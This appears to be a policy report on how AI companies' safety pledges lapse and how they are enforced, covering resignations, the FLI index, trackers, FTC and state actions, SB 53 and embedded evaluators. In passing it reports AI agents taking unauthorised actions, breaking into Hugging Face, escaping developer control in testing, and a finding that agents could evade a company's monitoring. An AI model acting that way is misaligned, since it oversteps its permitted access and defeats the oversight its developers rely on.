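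The safety employee who resigned mainly criticized OpenAI's policy of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The criticism is serious, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its word, because the company has always defended the policy openly.

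OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure they didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had shelved a launch of its Astra model the same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So at least one check still worked when Robinson's essay appeared, though he could reasonably answer that a nuclear plant doesn't rely on catching faults so late.

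Leike's 2024 resignation is still the most useful evidence among these departures because he led the team that was supposed to get the compute, he said the team was short of it, and other people later confirmed this. A resignation is much weaker evidence about a pledge if the person didn't work on the measure or describes only a general mood. Even insiders can only guess at their colleagues' reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't say why everyone else had left, though he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for what it was building.

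Departures are also very common at OpenAI. Gizmodo compares leading safety work there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list and the names in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) give seven departures of senior people in safety or ethics between May 2024 and August 2026. Sutskever and Robinson bring the total to at least nine over the 30 months to October 2026:

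- Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage in 2024
- Andrea Vallone in 2025
- Sandhini Agarwal, Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Chloé Bakalar and David Robinson in 2026

If people left at random at that rate, about 83% of six-month periods would include at least one departure. The real departures were clustered, so the true share is somewhat lower. Still, when an OpenAI pledge lapses, someone senior will probably have left in the previous six months, whether or not the two are connected.

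A company can still do what it promised after these signs appear. By September 2026, Anthropic had lost its head of safeguards research and dropped its general promise to pause. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions.

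A resignation is most useful for deciding what to check next. After Robinson's, that would be whether OpenAI still publishes its safety reports on launch day and in as much detail as before.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, the best-known attempt to grade the companies. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

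The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

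The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Readers can check the panel's basic point against the old and new texts, which are public. But "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. Anthropic openly dropped its general promise, while OpenAI added a clause that it can use only under four conditions. The summary of findings gives no example of what Meta changed.

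The grades themselves warrant more caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several panel members share its concerns. Such a panel may well grade more harshly than others would. The grades also depend on the choice of indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position more than safety practice. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey.

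Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. That may explain part of its low grade. But Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights.

Small changes in a grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions, although one passage of the new report still gives it a C+. Its score is 2.28, and the cutoff for a C+ appears to be 2.30. Between editions, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Any of these changes could have moved the score by 0.02 without OpenAI doing anything differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

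The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. The evidence sheets and survey answers behind the grades are therefore more useful than the grades to someone following one pledge. They can compare a company's answers in two editions, as they would two versions of a policy.

### Other trackers

Several other projects follow the same companies, and they differ in whether they can detect a change:

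- **METR** lists the published versions of each company's safety framework, which makes it the easiest place to find an older text for comparison.
- **The Midas Project**, where Gallagher works, looks for changes in safety policies and for cases where a company didn't follow its own.
- **SaferAI** scores the frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.
- **AI Lab Watch** and **AI Safety Claims**, both by Zach Stein-Perlman, examine what companies do about catastrophic risks and what they say about their own tests.
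- **The Foundation Model Transparency Index**, from Stanford University, scored how much companies disclose about their models in October 2023 and May 2024.
- **The OECD**, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared the companies' voluntary reports to the G7 in September 2025.

The first two are the most useful for spotting the signs in the table, because they help readers compare an old text with a new one.

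Trackers can also go out of date. When the Future of Life Institute listed Stein-Perlman's two sites in July 2026, neither had been updated since September 2025. Someone who relied on them alone would have missed Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. It helps to check the date of a tracker's last update before concluding that nothing has changed.

### From a sign to a probability

Suppose Brightwater has pledged to publish a safety report with every model, and an observer thinks the pledge has a 40% chance of lapsing within two years. How worried should the observer be if a report then misses its due date?

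The answer depends on how often the sign appears before a lapse and how often it appears anyway. Say that 60% of pledges that lapse show a missed date first, and so do 20% of pledges that companies keep. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI pledges. The starting figure of 40% is at least close to the share of companies in the study of emissions targets that didn't report success. Among 100 such pledges, the numbers would be:

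| | Lapsed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed date | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| No missed date | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 36 pledges with a missed date, 24 lapse, so the chance rises from 40% to 67%. As a formula:

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

One in three pledges with this sign is still kept, so it would be wrong to announce that Brightwater has broken its word. If a company reports by every date, the chance that it breaks its pledge falls to 25% (16 of 64).

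The increase comes entirely from the gap between 60% and 20%. Senior departures are so frequent at OpenAI that the figures for that sign might be closer to 90% and 80%. The same calculation then gives 43%, barely above the starting point.

A second sign counts for less than it seems to, because the two signs probably aren't independent. If Brightwater also softened its wording, the chance would rise to 86% under the assumption that the signs were independent and equally strong. But both may have the same cause. For example, the person who wrote the reports may have left, so that the next one came late and a colleague wrote a more cautious promise.

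### Why failed cases make the signs look too good

Nine of the eleven cases in the timing table had a visible sign. Most of the eleven are famous because something went wrong, so they don't give the formula a reliable estimate of how often signs appear before failures, even though the share in the table is about 80%. The formula also needs the rate at which the same signs appear when a company keeps its pledge, and these cases don't provide it.

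That number could be high. Anthropic postponed a security project by four and a half months, then reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It also closed an older programme for reporting flaws, and the replacement mostly covered more. If either measure had failed, the table would now list the delay or the closure as the first visible sign. If 60% of kept pledges also showed a missed date, Brightwater's missed date would leave the chance of a lapse unchanged at 40%.

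The 80% figure is probably also too high. Anyone who knows that a pledge failed can search the preceding year until they find something that looks like a sign, and an AI company has many departures and rewritten documents in a year. Measures that ended without a visible sign may never have been discovered, in which case they are missing from the table.

A fair test of these signs would start with a full list of pledges from a given date, including the dull ones. The 16 White House signatories made eight commitments each, or 128 in all, although many are too vague to tell whether the company kept them. The researchers would have to define each sign before looking at the outcomes. One group could then record when each sign appeared, while a second group judges what became of each pledge without seeing those records. The signs would also have to predict outcomes for new pledges, not just fit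 the ones that suggested them.

The test would need many cases. If researchers followed 40 pledges, and 10 of the 15 that showed a missed date lapsed, the rate would again be 67%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. The low end is barely above the 40% the observer began with. The real uncertainty is even larger because the pledges come from a handful of companies that react to one another.

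## Who can hold a company to its pledge

An observer who thinks a pledge is lapsing can say so, but can't force the company to act. In American law, a promise to the public usually isn't a contract, so nobody can sue just because the company broke it. An enforcer needs another basis, such as a customer whom the promise misled, a statute, or a right to inspect the company.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

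The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Whether Brightwater's January promise to watermark every picture from 30 June deceives anyone depends on how the company breaks it:

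- In May it openly announces that it has changed its mind. This probably isn't deceptive if Brightwater meant what it said in January.
- It had already decided in January to give the engineers other work. The promise was deceptive from the start, but the FTC would need internal records to prove it.
- It stops marking pictures in September and leaves up a help page claiming that every picture has a watermark. The page is now false, and anyone with a picture and a checker can show it.

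Letting a pledge lapse silently can therefore be a bigger legal risk than openly withdrawing it. The rule also suits some pledges better than others. A watermark may affect whether people use a chatbot, as OpenAI's survey suggested, but probably few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training.

The FTC has used its ban on deceptive practices most visibly against companies that broke privacy promises. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can put the company under an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

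The FTC turned to AI safety in 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't previously disclosed. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays one unnamed person's account of the demands. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to question top executives and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

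The request for marketing materials matters most for pledges, because the FTC can compare a company's statements to customers with its own records. A demand for documents isn't an accusation, though, and the agency may decide that the companies didn't mislead anyone.

### Attorneys general in court

States have similar consumer protection laws, and two attorneys general used theirs against OpenAI in 2026. Florida's James Uthmeier sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that he is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

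The Californian case concerns pledges more directly. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

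According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but a poor one to the charge that it misled the public, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring true.

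California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A court may find a great many violations if a company misled the public at large, and 400 would bring the maximum penalty to $1 million. But the evidence is hard to get. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If he is right, even a state with legal power to demand documents has trouble finding out what happens inside the company.

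In November four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They are seeking a court order but no money. Private plaintiffs in California must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult here. The groups also open their case with the dangers of the technology, so a victory might establish little about broken promises.

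### Three laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). To enforce this, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York and Illinois have copied most of these rules.

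| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Highest fine for breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
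| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and most of the Illinois terms come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The California and New York laws list ten topics that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but they let the company decide how strict to be. A promise in the framework is legally binding only while it remains there, and the company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic could therefore drop its general promise to pause as long as it gave its reasons.

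The 30-day deadline for publishing changes may also leave a gap. Read literally, the law would let a company change a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. When it released the model, the company would still have to publish a report summarising how it followed its framework, so a careful reader might notice the change.

Legislators weakened these laws before they took effect. California cut its highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York lowered its fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they don't apply to a company that stops watermarking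 its pictures.

In California, a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. That could be one reason the title page of Bonta's complaint cites the older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Illinois also requires an independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Carahsoft, a technology reseller that summarises the law for government suppliers, says the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

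An auditor could check things that outsiders almost never can, such as whether a safeguard was running on launch day. But the audit, like the certification of chemical companies under Responsible Care, tests only whether a company follows its own plan, and that plan may be weak.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

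OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which this one couldn't. It has no definitive test for that kind of autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

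The statute excuses a company that wrongly says it complied if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it offers no such excuse for failing to comply. Ambiguous wording might therefore protect OpenAI's claim that it had followed its framework, but a court would still have to decide whether it had. The court would also have to decide whether a company can wait until launch day to decide what its own rule means, which would leave the public without warning.

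No outcome has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So far the complaint has only made OpenAI explain publicly how it interprets its own rule.

### Assessors with a desk inside the company

Assessors inside a company can watch a decision while it can still be changed, whereas courts work with documents, usually long after the event. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

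OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and request that a report be delayed.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but METR has less power. A bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR is there because the company invited it, and its only sanction is to publish.

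Publication can still have some effect. In another project, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Their October report described several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the project began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though the Hugging Face break-in was also pushing it to do so. Findings like these also give an attorney general concrete evidence to compare with a company's public assurances.

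The right to delay a report matters most just before a launch, since a warning published a month later can't stop the release. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating in the report when they finished and how long any delay lasted. Under SB 53, a company that redacts part of a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Embedded assessors could ask for the same terms for their reports.

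### Directors, officers and whistleblowers

A board has the most power inside a company, since it can refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally and mostly see what executives show them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but was unable to prevent his return. Anthropic's board has to approve a Risk Report only in a narrow case.

An officer named as responsible for the pledge notices problems earlier, because others have to ask that person before reassigning the engineers. But the officer usually works for the executives whose launch the measure would delay. Even a senior advocate may not be enough. OpenAI's alignment team didn't get its promised computing power despite having a cofounder's seniority behind it.

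Whistleblowers don't need anyone's approval, but they normally come forward after the damage is done. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report.

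*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that removed contractors and limited the new rights to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. "Illusion" is probably too strong, because other employees who report violations of law keep California's general protection. Still, a Brightwater engineer who sees the watermark disappear has nothing to report under SB 53.

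These arrangements work best together. If an officer must ask the board in writing before suspending a measure, the decision leaves a dated record that a whistleblower can point to and an attorney general can demand.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If a company is punished for breaking a promise but not for making none, a sensible lawyer will advise silence. Something like this happened in Canada in June 2024, when a new law required companies to be able to substantiate their environmental claims. Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil sands producers, removed the content from its website and blamed the law. The emissions targets that disappeared more often under compulsory disclosure also fit this pattern.

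The public doesn't always lose when a company withdraws a pledge. The Royal Bank of Canada dropped its sustainable finance target in 2025, citing the same law, and said that its method might not have measured some of that finance properly. If so, the threat of liability led the bank to withdraw a figure that the public shouldn't have relied on.

The AI companies' frameworks only partly fit the objection. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. But Anthropic's footnote about rivals and xAI's switch from "would" to "may" came before California's governor signed the law in September 2025, so both companies had begun weakening their promises before any state could fine them for breaking one.

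The state laws also require large developers to have a framework, so they can't take the easiest way out by having none, though they can still write a vaguer one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the law's requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

Companies will probably promise less if they are liable for breaking their promises, and some of that narrowing will make the promises more honest. Liability does the most damage where a law punishes a company as much for openly ending a promise as for secretly breaking it. A better law would fine companies that depart from a promise without announcing it, let them withdraw openly, and set a minimum that every framework must meet. Where no law applies, campaigners can do some of the enforcing, as they did with cage-free egg pledges.

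### A vague pledge, redrafted

Suppose Brightwater's website reads: "We are committed to helping people recognise AI-generated content." No regulator could do much with that sentence. Here is what it would take to make the pledge enforceable:

| Addition | New wording | What it costs Brightwater |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Every picture from our image generators will carry a watermark, whether it comes from our apps or from customers' software." | Business customers who want unmarked pictures may go to a rival. |
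| Date | "This starts on 30 June." | If the watermark isn't ready, a launch planned for July has to wait. |
| Owner | "Our head of image products is responsible and must approve in writing any transfer of staff or chip time away from this work." | Managers can't quietly borrow the engineers, and one of them takes the blame for a failure. |
| Evidence | "Every three months an outside tester will make 1,000 pictures, shrink them, and publish the share with a readable watermark. We will keep it above 95%." | It pays the tester and can't hide a bad result. |
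| Exit terms | "The pledge ends if a law requires an equally strong mark on the same pictures, or if we adopt a mark that does as well in the same test. If we stop for any other reason, we will call it a withdrawal." | It can't present a retreat as an update, or use a rival's conduct as an excuse. |
| Notice period | "We will announce any weakening, with the reason, 90 days before it takes effect." | It has to keep a measure it no longer wants for another 90 days. |

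A sample of 1,000 pictures is large enough to be useful. If 95% of all pictures have a readable watermark, the test result will normally be within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure. Brightwater would therefore be wise to aim for 97% or more, which adds to its costs.

The clause about the owner would have helped with the slow decline described earlier, because the person responsible for the watermark would have had to sign for each loan of an engineer or chip time. That person might have signed anyway, but the signatures would have left a record of the loans.

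Brightwater's lawyers would probably object most to the exit terms and the notice period. But the notice period is fairly cheap. The watermark in the earlier example cost $2.6 million a year, so running it for 90 more days would be a one-time cost of about $640,000. Customers could switch, staff could object, and officials could ask questions while the watermark was still working. If Brightwater stopped without notice, it would break a specific promise that anyone could test, and an attorney general could sue over it.
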